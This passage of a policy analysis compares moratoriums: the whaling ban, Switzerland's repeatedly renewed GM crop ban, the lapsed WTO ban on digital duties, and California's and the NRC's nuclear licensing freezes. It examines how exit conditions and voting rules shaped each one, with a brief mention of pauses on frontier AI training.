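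Opponents of whaling also failed at Hobart, where a proposed South Atlantic sanctuary again fell short of the necessary majority. Its supporters have been trying to create it since the 1990s, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). The three-quarters rule that preserves the moratorium has also kept the sanctuary out of the Schedule.

### A ban that did have an end date

The Indian Ocean Sanctuary can be compared with the moratorium because both fell under the same commission and voting rule. Members created the sanctuary in 1979 for ten years and then extended it to 24 October 1992.

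The next change came in 1992, when members deleted the sentence with the end date and replaced it with one that says only that they will review the ban in 2002, as the International Whaling Commission's circular shows. The press wrongly reported this as an extension to 2002. The change took effect on 8 October, sixteen days before the sanctuary would have expired. In 2002 members agreed to keep the ban and did not discuss when to review it again.

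The sanctuary had a real end date, which forced two votes before members removed it. At each vote, opponents could have ended the sanctuary with just over a quarter of the votes, but they failed to do so. One reason may be that the stakes were low. The moratorium already covered the Indian Ocean by 1989, so letting the sanctuary lapse would not have allowed anyone bound by the moratorium to hunt there. A vote on renewing the moratorium itself in 1992, with Iceland walking out and the Americans undecided, would have been much more contested, and it is hard to say who would have won. A sunset clause ends a measure only if opponents have enough votes to block renewal, and a large enough majority can remove the clause altogether.

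### Catches and whale numbers

Whalers kill far fewer whales than they did before the ban. The commission's commercial limits for 1983 allowed about 12,400. Whalers have killed more than 45,000 since 1986, according to *IWC70 Hobart 2026* (Jennifer D., 2026), an article on a French environmental news site. That is roughly 1,100 a year. In 2023 the three countries that still hunted commercially caught 825.

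| Country | Why the ban does not bind it | Whales caught in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | It objected to the 1982 decision | 507 |
| Japan | It left the commission in 2019 | 294 |
| Iceland | It rejoined in 2002 with a reservation | 24 |

Iceland's whalers caught nothing in 2024 or 2025. Norway set a quota of 1,000 minke whales for 2023, and its whalers took about half. The ban does not apply to Norway, so the shortfall was probably due to weak demand for whale meat. Weak demand has presumably also made governments less willing to push diplomatically to reopen the trade.

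Norway bases its quotas on the commission's own formula, but it can adjust the formula to suit itself. Under the 1994 resolution, no one may modify the official version without the commission's instruction. Aldrin and colleagues, Norwegian statisticians, tested versions meant to leave the stock at 66% or 69% of its original size. The traditional settings, measured the same way, leave it at 72% to 78%. Their paper is a technical exercise and the lower targets may well be safe, but a country that certifies its own quotas can choose its own target.

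Many whale populations have grown a great deal. About 50,000 humpbacks were on their yearly migration to the Antarctic in September 2026, according to a photo caption in The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell to around 450 in the 1950s and had recovered to about 25,000 by 2019, more than 90% of their estimated original number. But Antarctic blue whales are still at a small fraction of their original number, and the right whales of the North Atlantic and North Pacific remain in danger of extinction.

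Several of the most depleted species were protected before the moratorium, so not all of this is due to it. For southern humpbacks, the best-known success, the important decision came about twenty years before the moratorium. The catch tables that the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1979 list the blue, humpback, right, fin and sei whales of the Southern Hemisphere as protected stocks with no commercial catch. The main Antarctic catch still allowed was 8,102 minke whales, the most abundant of the large species there. The moratorium did stop hunting of some other stocks, such as fin whales in the North Atlantic, and a blanket ban is easier to police than a list of exceptions.

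### Did the whalers meet the condition?

Whaling countries say that they met the scientific condition and that their opponents then invented new ones. The 1982 text mentions scientific advice and an assessment of stocks, but not inspectors, DNA registers or the welfare of whales. By 1992 Gambell thought that the Antarctic minkes, then estimated at 750,000, "should be able to sustain modest catches". A year later the scientists all supported a formula for setting those catches.

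The list of requirements did grow after 1982. Fischer's 2004 package included a code of conduct for research whaling, customs documents for whale meat and a rule against unnecessary suffering. Members had also agreed in 1998 to subtract from the commercial limits all other deaths caused by people, including those from drowning in fishing nets or colliding with ships. With 60 such deaths a year, the healthy stock in the earlier example would have a limit of 190 instead of 250. This rule is sensible, because those deaths reduce the stock just as whaling does, but whalers had not been told about it in 1982.

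Morishita calls the inspection scheme a "new hurdle" that the commission set up when it adopted the formula in 1994, but the scheme is older than that. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000) traces the scheme and its main elements to 1992, before the scientists had finished. Hammond's 1993 resignation letter refers to it as something still to be completed. Members did add the condition after 1982, but they announced it before the whalers had met the scientific condition.

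They also had a good reason, because in 1994 the commission learned that the Soviet Union had for years greatly under-reported its catches, including many blue, humpback and right whales. Later work in Soviet archives put the number of unreported kills at around 180,000 worldwide. The formula relies on accurate records of past catches to calculate how large a stock used to be. Suppose the healthy stock in the example had really started with 30,000 whales, and whalers had concealed the difference. Its present 16,000 would then be 53% of the original number, just below the cut-off, and the correct limit would be zero instead of 250.

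The scientists had foreseen this to some extent, so they ran simulations in which actual catches were twice the reported level. But no formula can help if whalers ignore the limits it produces. Under the observer scheme that began in 1972, whaling countries mostly exchanged observers with each other, as Japan and the Soviet Union did. Most of the Soviet fraud took place before then, so the exchange may have worked better than it sounds. Still, other members understandably wanted observers from countries that did not hunt whales.

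Enforcement was therefore a real problem, but members could probably have solved it. By 2004 they knew roughly what a workable scheme would contain, though they disagreed about the cost and the number of observers. Each side blames the other for the failure. Opponents of whaling said the whaling countries resisted international observers and refused to pay. Morishita says that whenever his side accepted a condition, the other side proposed a new one. It is hard to tell from the minutes of a negotiation which side was bargaining in good faith.

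Governments' actions when inspection was not at issue are better evidence. They created the Southern Ocean sanctuary "irrespective of the conservation status" of its whales, so better counting or policing would not be grounds for lifting it. An outside review for the Scientific Committee concluded in 2004 that the sanctuary was not ecologically justified, but it remains in place. Gummer had told the Glasgow meeting that the world would not allow "a return to the barbarity of the past", which is an objection to whaling itself rather than to bad data. Andresen (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*. He thought that most members had in effect replaced the treaty's goal, conserving whales so that people could hunt them, with preserving whales for their own sake. He considered the commission increasingly ineffective by the old standard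 but very effective by the new one.

The ban also gained support from outside the commission. In 1997 and 2000, Japan asked the members of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, to relax the trade ban on Antarctic minke whales. According to Morishita, the treaty's secretariat agreed in 2000 that these whales did not meet the biological criteria for the strictest protection, but recommended keeping that protection because the whaling moratorium was still in force.

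Both explanations are partly right. Some governments might have accepted whaling under a strict inspection scheme, and for them the obstacle was the unfinished talks. Others would not have accepted it on any terms. Changing the catch limits required three-quarters of the votes, so as long as the second group held more than a quarter, the limits would have stayed at zero even if the whalers had met every condition.

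## Bans with an end date that kept being renewed: Swiss gene-modified crops and WTO digital duties

The whaling moratorium stays in force by default, but two other temporary bans were set to expire on a fixed date unless renewed. One is Switzerland's ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops. Swiss legislators have renewed it five times, and it now runs to the end of 2030. The other was a ban on customs duties for digital trade among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trade ministers renewed it for almost 28 years, until they failed to agree in March 2026 and it lapsed.

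### A five-year ban on GM crops

Swiss voters imposed the ban against the advice of their government and Parliament. In October 2002 the National Council, the lower house, rejected a five-year moratorium by 90 votes to 83. Within days, environmental groups and the Green Party announced a popular initiative, which lets citizens force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting signatures. Their amendment would bar Swiss farmers from using GM organisms for five years. In June 2005 the lower house opposed it by 93 to 92, after its president broke a tie. That November, 55.7% of voters approved it, with majorities in every canton. This history comes from Barras, Benteli and colleagues (2024), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a University of Bern chronicle of Swiss politics.

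Campaigners said the ban would give researchers time to study the risks and find out whether GM and conventional crops could grow side by side. But in a survey after the vote, 68% of those who had voted thought it was a general ban on producing GM food and not just a moratorium. Opponents later complained that Parliament had stretched a short pause beyond what the people had agreed to. The survey weakens that complaint but doesn't refute it, because the text of the ban said five years.

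The ban only stops the authorities from approving GM plants, seeds and animals for farming, gardening or forestry. Laboratories can still work with them, researchers can run field trials, and importers can bring in approved GM food and animal feed. *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), by the lower house's science committee (Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates), found no noticeable effect on the Swiss economy. The ban has probably lasted partly because few people lose much from it.

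### The research that was meant to inform the decision

A week after the referendum, the government launched National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59) to study the benefits and risks of GM plants. The Swiss National Science Foundation presented the approved projects, worth 9 million francs, in 2007. Some researchers would study effects on soil and wild plants, one group would try to make wheat resistant to mildew, and others would look at the economics and politics.

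The government wanted the research results before the ban expired in November 2010, but it did not expect the final report until mid-2012, according to *GMO-free agriculture*, the Swiss Federal Council's statement on the first extension. In 2009 it therefore asked Parliament for three more years, so that the researchers could finish without too much political pressure. Opponents replied that whether to allow GM crops was a political question that research could not answer. Parliament approved the extension in March 2010.

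That extension also made later ones easier. The original ban was in the constitution, so adopting it had required a majority of both voters and cantons. The extension went into an ordinary law, the Gene Technology Act, which Parliament can amend by simple majorities in both houses. Citizens who disagree can still collect signatures to force a referendum, but nobody did so after the 2017 renewal.

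The next decision came in 2012, as the research was finishing. On 15 August the lower house's economic committee backed an extension to the end of 2017. The NRP 59 researchers presented their results on 28 August, and the lower house approved the extension on 26 September by 112 votes to 62. *Agrarpolitik 2014–2017* (2012), in the official parliamentary record, the Amtliches Bulletin, records the debate.

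Christian Wasserfallen, who chaired the science committee, formally rebuked the economic committee for deciding before the results were out. His own committee normally handled the gene technology law and had heard preliminary findings in May. Ruedi Noser, a fellow Liberal, pointed out that Parliament had extended the ban the first time to wait for these results. He also argued that Parliament would breach the constitution if it kept prolonging a moratorium without asking the people again.

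The researchers had concluded that GM plants posed no risk to health or the environment, according to Barras and colleagues. But in 2011, researchers from ETH Zurich and a federal agricultural station had found that GM crops were expensive to grow, and that the extra yield did not always cover the cost of keeping the plants from contaminating neighbouring fields. Every franc spent on research required another 1.26 francs to secure the trial sites.

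The safety finding did not end the ban, because many legislators had reasons other than safety for keeping it. Louis Schelbert, a Green, told the lower house that Swiss farmers' good products proved they did not need GM crops, and that the public agreed. The Social Democrat Hildegard Fässler made a similar point about public opinion. In later debates, supporters of the ban said that farms were too small and close together to keep GM and conventional crops apart, and that a "GM-free" label helped to sell Swiss food.

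Voters in 2005 had also approved a ban for a fixed period and set no condition for lifting it. Nobody had promised to end the ban if the crops turned out to be safe, so legislators could accept the research and still vote for another term. Noser's complaint about the timing was fair, but waiting a few weeks probably would not have changed the result. The majority instead asked the government for another study, due in June 2016, to weigh the costs and benefits of GM plants for Switzerland.

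### Five extensions

The upper house, the Council of States, agreed to the second extension in December 2012, by a clear margin according to SAG's *Ständerat spricht sich für die Verlängerung des Gentechmoratoriums aus* (2012), a press release from a group that campaigns against GM farming. Three more extensions followed.

| Parliament's decision | New end date | Lower house | Upper house | Main reason given |
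|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | November 2013 | 114 to 74 | 33 to 10 | NRP 59 had not finished |
| March 2013 | End of 2017 | 112 to 62 | Clear majority | Farmers and the public saw no need for GM crops |
| June 2017 | End of 2021 | 157 to 36 | 30 to 13 | Doubts about safety, and no demand |
| March 2022 | End of 2025 | None against, 69 abstentions | None against, 3 abstentions | No political consensus, and open questions about newer techniques |
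| June 2025 | End of 2030 | 153 to 42 | None against, 2 abstentions | The law on newer techniques was not ready |

(The lower-house counts for 2013 and 2025 come from earlier votes on the extension, and the other lower-house counts from final votes.)

Support for the ban in Parliament did not fall after the research was finished. In the lower house it rose from 61% of those voting yes or no in 2010 to 81% in 2017, and was still 78% in 2025, though the bills differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The public seems to have supported the ban too. In 2018 voters heavily rejected a farming initiative that would have permanently banned GM crops, along with many other measures, but in a survey afterwards four out of five people still supported that part of it.

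In December 2016, the Swiss lower house voted 144 to 42 against immediately ending the ban on gene-modified crops. This suggests that the ban has lasted because most legislators wanted it to.

The same day, the lower house almost voted to remove the end date. Its science committee proposed an unlimited ban, arguing that research was moving slowly and Parliament could lift the ban if something new turned up. Like the whaling moratorium, the GM crop ban would then have continued until it was lifted, instead of expiring unless it was renewed. The house chose four more years instead, by 98 votes to 89. Five members switching sides would have changed the result, although the upper house would still have had to agree. The upper house turned down an eight-year extension the following March, as Swissinfo's *Parliament backs extension of GMO moratorium* also reported.

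A short renewal suited several groups. Legislators who wanted GM crops banned for good got another four years, and those who only wanted to wait could see the decision as temporary. A similar ambiguity helped the whaling moratorium pass in 1982. Unlike the moratorium's supporters, the Swiss had to rebuild their coalition every few years.

### No rules for growing GM crops after the ban

Switzerland also needed rules to apply once the ban ended, and the government tried twice to write them. In January 2013 it proposed minimum distances between GM and conventional fields of 12 metres for potatoes, soya and wheat and 100 metres for maize. The farmers' union thought the distances too short, while a biosafety expert at the federal agricultural station said they were double what research recommended. Two thirds of respondents to the consultation rejected the plan.

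In 2016 the government tried again, with a scheme for special GM growing areas and separate supply chains. The lower house deleted it from the bill by 142 votes to 47, and the upper house did the same by 25 to 18. Doris Leuthard, the minister responsible, complained that Parliament had chosen a very restrictive course.

Legislators thus voted for an end date and, in the same bill, against the rules that would have made it workable. Without those rules, the country was not ready for GM crops in 2021. An official at the federal environment office had warned in 2014 that the government could not extend the moratorium indefinitely without good reason, but the lack of rules was becoming a reason to extend it.

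### The law on newer breeding techniques

Opponents of the ban made their main gain in 2022, on genome editing, a technology that barely figured in the 2005 debate. It lets breeders change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. Some of the resulting plants are practically impossible to tell from conventional ones. The Swiss government nevertheless treats genome-edited plants as GM organisms, so the ban covers them.

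When the fourth extension came up in 2021, the lower house voted to keep the ban unchanged. The upper house split 21 to 21 on exempting organisms without foreign genes, and its president broke the tie in favour of the exemption. By then several large retailers and farming organisations wanted access to the new techniques, and the farmers' union had become more open to discussing them. The two houses compromised by extending the ban without the exemption but instructing the government to draft a law by mid-2024 under which it could approve such plants case by case, according to their risk.

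The argument took so long that Parliament passed the extension eleven weeks after the previous term expired. The gap presumably made little practical difference, because anyone who wanted to plant GM crops would have needed a permit first.

The government missed the 2024 deadline because it was waiting to see how the European Union would regulate the same plants, hoping to avoid new trade barriers. It postponed the bill to the middle of 2025, then decided to write a separate law and set a new target of early 2026. The science committee saw that Parliament would not have time to pass this law before the ban expired, and proposed extending the ban by two years. It skipped the usual public consultation because everyone's position was already known.

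The government asked for five years instead of two, and Parliament agreed, to gain time and avoid a gap in the rules, as Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025) reported. The business federation economiesuisse had called the request a new low point. It objected less to the two-year extension than to the government wanting more time when its own bill was already late. That worry seems reasonable, because an end date in 2030 gives the government much less reason to hurry, even though the committee had written that the extension should not slow the new law down.

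One cause of the delay has since gone. The EU's member states approved their new rules in April 2026 and the European Parliament approved them in June, according to *New Breeding Techniques for Plants* (2026), a statement from the DFG, Germany's main research funder. The Swiss Federal Council's *Greater legal certainty in plant breeding* (2026) announced that the government had adopted a related bill in September, which would make companies disclose patents on plant characteristics. Because this bill does not lift the ban on growing edited plants, they stay under the same ban as older GM crops until the separate law takes effect.

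### The WTO ban on digital duties

In May 1998 ministers from the WTO's member countries agreed that their governments would not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software and films sent over the internet. This moratorium restricted governments, not companies, and ministers had to keep renewing it. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), from the Canadian think tank IISD, recounts that they did so regularly for more than a quarter of a century. In 2024 they set it to expire in March 2026.

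The WTO decides by consensus, so any government willing to let the ban lapse could hold out for a shorter term or for something else it wanted.

Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 March 2026. The United States' main aim was a permanent ban on duties, which American business groups supported. Isabelle Icso (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce writes that the chamber pushed for one at the meeting. Four days of talks ran past midnight and ended without a deal. The chair, Cameroon's trade minister, said "we ran out of time".

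The US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) said that 164 members had agreed to extend the ban to the end of 2030 and that Brazil and Turkey had blocked the extension. Delegates from Africa, South America and Asia told the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the US position, that American negotiating strategy was largely responsible for the failure.

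Both accounts can be true. The Americans may have annoyed other delegations by first asking for a permanent ban, and still have ended with an offer that nearly everyone would take. Bloomberg Law, which has less of a stake in the matter, reported in *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) that the talks ended without an extension because delegations could not agree on how long it should be.

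Negotiators had also tied the ban to a plan for reforming the WTO. According to IISD, members could formally adopt the plan only if they also agreed on digital duties. Linking two issues can help a negotiation, because a government may accept a part it dislikes to get one it wants. Here, the link meant that the dispute over duties also held up the reform plan.

The talks moved to WTO headquarters in Geneva but have not revived the ban. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members later met for two days and decided nothing on reform or the "currently lapsed" moratorium.

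The lapse left each government free to charge digital duties unless another agreement prevents it, but did not itself impose any. A group of members had already negotiated an agreement that includes a ban on such duties. On 28 March, during the Yaoundé conference, several of them announced that they would try to bring it into force through interim arrangements, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives.

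That agreement binds only those who join. In July 2026 the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning its status within the WTO, while Singapore and China defended the arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The United States and Brazil had been on opposite sides in Yaoundé.

### Why one ban survived and the other lapsed

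If the American count is right, the WTO ban on digital duties had far more support when it lapsed than the Swiss ban on GM crops had when it was renewed in 2010. About 99% of WTO members would have accepted an extension to 2030, while the Swiss renewal passed the lower house with 61%. The decision rules explain the different outcomes. Under a consensus rule, the Swiss ban would have ended in 2010, because 74 members of the lower house voted against renewing it. If the WTO could have renewed its ban with the votes of three quarters of its 166 members, it would have needed 125 and, by the American count, had 164.

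Majority voting also helped the Swiss settle how long each extension should be, which they disagreed about as much as the trade ministers did. In 2016 and 2017 legislators considered proposals for no extension, four years, eight years and no limit. They voted on the options in turn, and four years won. Under consensus, members don't vote between options, so they can all want some extension and still end up with none.

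An end date gives opponents bargaining power, but how much depends on how many votes it takes to renew. The Swiss opponents got little in 2010 or 2012, because the ban's supporters could outvote them. They won the promise of a new law only after retailers and some farming groups had come to accept genome editing and the upper house had split evenly. Even then, they needed a bill that Parliament had to pass anyway, and the expiring ban provided one. Opponents of the whaling moratorium, which needs no renewal, have never had that opportunity. In Yaoundé, by contrast, Brazil and Turkey could block renewal without persuading anyone. But this much power can be hard to use well. The dispute over length suggests they wanted a shorter extension, and if so, they didn't get it.

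Because the Swiss ban had end dates, legislators had to defend it in public. Unlike the whaling commission in 1990, they had to vote, and most of their reasons and vote counts are on record. The reasons changed. In 2010 they said the research was unfinished, in 2017 that there was no demand for the crops, and in 2025 that a different law was late. A critic could fairly accuse them of moving the goalposts, as whaling countries accused the commission when it asked for inspectors. But the Swiss majority had never promised to end the ban once a condition was met, and it had to win a new vote for each extension.

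The deadlines were much less effective at getting the preparatory work done. NRP 59 presented its results nearly two years after the ban's original end date, and the law on newer techniques missed a deadline that Parliament had set to give itself enough time. Each time, prolonging the ban was easier than letting it lapse with the work unfinished. The officials and researchers doing that work could therefore expect Parliament to move the end date if they were late.

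## Licensing freezes with a stated exit condition: nuclear power in California and at the US regulator

The Swiss voters who banned GM crops set no condition for lifting the ban, and the whaling commission's 1982 text had only a vague one. Two American freezes on nuclear power had much clearer conditions. Since 1976 California has refused to approve new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. In August 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped issuing licences until it had replaced a rule about storing the same waste. The NRC resumed licensing after a little over two years, but California's freeze was still in force in 2026, fifty years after it began.

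Both were licensing freezes, which halt new permits but leave already licensed plants running.

### What California's law requires

Spent reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. American utilities once expected to send it away for reprocessing, so they built only small storage pools beside their reactors. The reprocessing plants did not materialise, and by the early 1980s about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had piled up nationwide. A committee of the California Assembly called the lack of an approved disposal method a "clog" in the system, which could lead to unpredictable costs or force reactors to shut down.

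In 1976 state lawmakers added conditions to the law under which the California Energy Commission approves power plants. One concerns reprocessing, but the waste disposal condition in the California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019) has mattered more. Before approving a nuclear plant, the commission must find that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposing of high-level waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The disposal must be "permanent and terminal", so safe storage is not enough. The finding does not require a disposal site to have been built.

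The commission would have to report a positive finding to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days before the freeze could end. If a majority of either house rejected the finding in that time, the commission would have to reconsider it. If the commission reached the same conclusion again, only a statute passed by both houses could keep the freeze in place.

California's freeze has a criterion for ending and a body to certify that it has been met, both of which the whaling moratorium lacks. It also has a procedure for restarting. The criterion leaves some room for judgment, because someone has to decide what counts as "demonstrated".

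The law exempts four reactors by name, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. The Diablo Canyon reactors began commercial operation in 1985 and 1986, about a decade into the freeze. They are now the only ones running in the state, and a 2022 law lets them continue until 2029 and 2030.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

By early 1978 the energy commission had found that the conditions were not met. Three utilities asked it to reconsider, and it refused in March, NRC official Ryan reported in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition* (1978). That year Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued to overturn the law.

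Under US law, only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, while states decide whether they need a plant and whether it makes economic sense. A state freeze meant to protect people from radiation would therefore have been invalid. California argued that its freeze was economic, because nobody could predict the cost of running a reactor without knowing what would happen to the waste. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the freeze. Justice White's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, accepted the state's declared purpose without investigating whether it was the real one.

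The utilities also pointed out that the NRC was still licensing reactors. In 1977 an environmental group had asked the NRC to stop until it had determined that a method of permanent disposal existed, and the NRC had refused. White answered that the NRC's decision showed only that building more plants was safe, and the state could still decide that building them was unwise.

The ruling relied partly on the fact that California had set no standards of its own for waste disposal and had left the federal government to develop and approve a method. If the state had written its own safety test for buried waste, the law would probably have failed in court. But leaving the method to the federal government also meant that California could not meet the exit condition by itself.

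Congress nearly declared the condition met. In April 1982 the Senate added a clause to a nuclear waste bill stating that the bill itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House removed the clause so that the bill would not override state law. If the clause had stayed in, California's freeze might have ended before anyone buried any waste.

It is hard to say how many plants the freeze prevented. The trial court found that the utilities would revive their plans if courts struck down the freeze and some related provisions. But the utilities told the Supreme Court that they would not build in California again unless courts also struck down most of the state's other rules for certifying plants.

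### Why the condition is still unmet

The 1982 bill became the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which was supposed to lead to a national repository, a permanent underground store for the waste. The federal government was due to start taking spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but technical problems, legal challenges, poor management and rising costs held up the project, according to *AB 2647* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications. Huber (2017), in an Arizona law journal, blames the act itself. He argues that Congress wanted careful decisions with input from the people most affected, and so created so many opportunities for challenge and delay that a solution became less likely.

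According to the Senate committee's June 2026 analysis, the energy commission has never found that the disposal condition has been met. The NRC has also never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists. California's law does not strictly require a working repository, but a federal licence for one would be the obvious evidence that the government had approved a disposal method.

The people who most wanted the freeze to end could do little to meet its exit condition. The energy commission can certify that a federal agency has approved a disposal method, but it cannot make the agency approve one. Utilities could not license a repository, so they went to court, and supporters of nuclear power later tried to change the law.

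In 2008 some lawmakers proposed repealing the freeze and asking state agencies to consider treating storage in steel containers as a permanent solution, which would have met the exit condition by redefining it. The bill died in committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*. A bill to exempt small reactors of up to 300 megawatts (summarised in BillTrack50, 2025) died in February 2026. Another 2026 bill proposed exempting only microreactors, which are smaller.

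The most successful of these bills was AB 2647, by Assemblymember Lisa Calderon. As introduced in February 2026, it would have exempted certain reactor designs, "effectively ending the moratorium", according to Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026). ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) reported that by early May lawmakers had turned the bill into a study of what nuclear power could do for the state. The Assembly approved the final version 71 to 1, and Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September, leaving the freeze in force.

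The study may still matter, because lawmakers have had little information about what the state loses by keeping the freeze. When state agencies modelled California's route to carbon-free electricity in 2021, they left out new nuclear plants because of it. The new law allows agencies to evaluate nuclear power despite the freeze. The energy commission must finish its assessment by 1 January 2028 and recommend changes to state law, including to the two sections that impose the freeze. The final text (reprinted in GovBuddy's *AB 2647*, 2026) also mentions reactors that companies might build after "amendments to" those sections. Its drafters evidently thought that if the freeze ended, it would be because lawmakers had rewritten the condition for ending it.

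A study commissioned by Hawaii, however, concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its ban, according to Canary Media.

### States that dropped the condition

California was one of the first states to restrict new nuclear plants, and a dozen or more others followed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors, names the lack of a federal waste repository as a primary reason for the restrictions, along with safety, cost overruns and public opposition after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Many of these laws, like California's, made new plants conditional on permanent disposal of the waste. Others required legislators or voters to approve new plants, and Minnesota's bans new reactors outright.

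Six states have fully lifted their bans since 2016: Wisconsin in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021, West Virginia in 2022, and Illinois and New Jersey in 2026. Legislators did this by changing or removing the requirements. None of the bans ended because a permanent repository had opened, since the United States had none during that period.

New Jersey, the clearest example, replaced a condition that only the federal government could meet with one that a developer can meet. Its old law made new plants depend on a federal solution for permanent waste disposal. The law that Governor Mikie Sherrill signed in April 2026 lets the state's environment commissioner approve a plant "based on safe, [Nuclear Regulatory Commission]–compliant waste storage", as quoted in Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade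 association, says in *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums* that a developer now needs only a way to store the waste on site. Kentucky had also changed its requirement for permanent disposal, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

Illinois lifted its ban in stages. Governor J.B. Pritzker vetoed a repeal bill in 2023, but later that year he agreed to allow projects of up to 300 megawatts from 2026. *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reported that by August 2025 he was signalling support for full repeal. He signed the repeal in early 2026 and called for at least two gigawatts of new nuclear capacity. The small-reactor exemption had taken effect only that year, so the state cannot have learned much from it about how new reactors perform. Politicians had probably changed their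 minds for other reasons, such as demand for electricity and climate targets.

The Nuclear Energy Institute counts eight states that still have bans: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. California's lawmakers could repeal theirs by an ordinary majority vote, rather than the three-quarters vote the whaling commission needs. So far, repeal bills have not advanced far enough to show how many legislators would support them.

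### The NRC's two-year suspension

The NRC also had to deal with the missing repository, because federal environmental law required it to consider what would happen to a reactor's spent fuel after the reactor closed. It relied on a general rule instead of assessing each plant separately, and based that rule on what it called its Waste Confidence Decision. In the 2010 version of that decision, the NRC found that plants could store spent fuel safely for at least 60 years after their licences ended, and that there was "reasonable assurance" that enough repository space would be available "when necessary".

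In June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the rule. The judges ruled that the NRC had to examine what would happen if nobody ever built a repository. They also found that the agency had not properly studied leaks and fires in the pools where plants keep spent fuel.

Ten days later, 24 groups asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to freeze final licensing decisions until it had dealt with the ruling, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *NRC Halts Nuclear Reactor Licensing Decisions* (2012). All five commissioners agreed. The NRC's order stopped only the last step, issuing licences that depended on the rule. Staff continued to review applications, and most hearings went ahead.

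| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 June 2012 | The court strikes down the rule |
| 18 June 2012 | Campaign groups ask for a freeze |
| 7 August 2012 | The NRC suspends final licensing decisions |
| September 2012 | The NRC tells its staff to write an environmental study and a new rule, with a deadline of 5 September 2014 |
| 13 September 2013 | The NRC publishes a draft rule |
| 20 December 2013 | Public comments close, after 13 meetings and more than 33,000 submissions |
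| 26 August 2014 | The NRC approves the final rule and orders an end to the suspension |
| October 2014 | The rule takes effect and licensing resumes |

The commissioners approved the rule ten days before the deadline. The environmental study behind it covered leaks, fires and the possibility that no repository ever opens. In its order lifting the suspension, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that the new rule applies the study's results to all plants. Opponents therefore generally cannot dispute them again when challenging a particular licence. The NRC rejected, or told its licensing boards to reject, all but two of the 22 such objections that had accumulated during the freeze.

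The freeze seems to have had little effect on the industry. It affected 24 licensing actions, including 12 applications to build and operate new reactors and eight to renew the licences of existing ones. But only two of the 24 were ready for a final decision when it ended, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC approves final rule on used fuel storage*. The regulator approved one of these, a 20-year extension for the Limerick plant, in the week the new rule took effect, as Dillon (2014) reported in *NRC Rule for Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel Takes Effect*.

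### Conditions a regulator can and cannot meet

Both freezes arose from the lack of a repository. The NRC's freeze ended without one because the court had told the NRC only to study the problem. The NRC could do the study with its own staff and then decide that the work was complete, though opponents could go back to court if they disagreed. California's law requires a solution, and although the state's energy commission can decide whether that condition has been met, it has to wait for the federal government to meet it.

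The NRC also had stronger reasons to finish. Its official notice, *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014), gave the purpose of the new rule as "to preserve the efficiency of the NRC's licensing process". Licensing is a large part of the agency's job, and applicants were waiting. They and their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, filed responses when the campaign groups asked for the freeze, and the institute welcomed its end in *Nuclear Industry Commends NRC for Finalizing Used Fuel Storage Rule* (2014). They clearly wanted licensing to resume, but this is only indirect evidence that they made the NRC work faster.

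California had no comparable queue. Its law allows the energy commission to process applications during the freeze, but planning a nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one before filing the first notice. Few companies would spend that much without knowing whether or when they could start building. A long freeze can therefore drive away the applicants who would otherwise push to end it.

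A body that can meet the condition for ending its own freeze may meet it too easily. The NRC's new rule did not remove any waste from the reactor sites. Opponents of the rule prepared to sue as soon as it took effect, and environmental groups later asked for a second suspension until the NRC made a separate decision about safety. But the court had asked for a better study, not a freeze until the waste had somewhere to go. The NRC had refused that kind of freeze in 1977. Under one, it would have had to wait for the Department of Energy, which is responsible for building a repository, and the freeze could easily have lasted as long as California's.

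Anyone who writes an exit condition, whether for reactors or for a freeze on training frontier AI models, needs to know who can meet it and whether they are willing to. The whaling commission could have finished its inspection scheme without outside help, but some of its members did not want whaling to resume on any terms.

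## Research pauses that ended: recombinant DNA and dangerous-virus experiments

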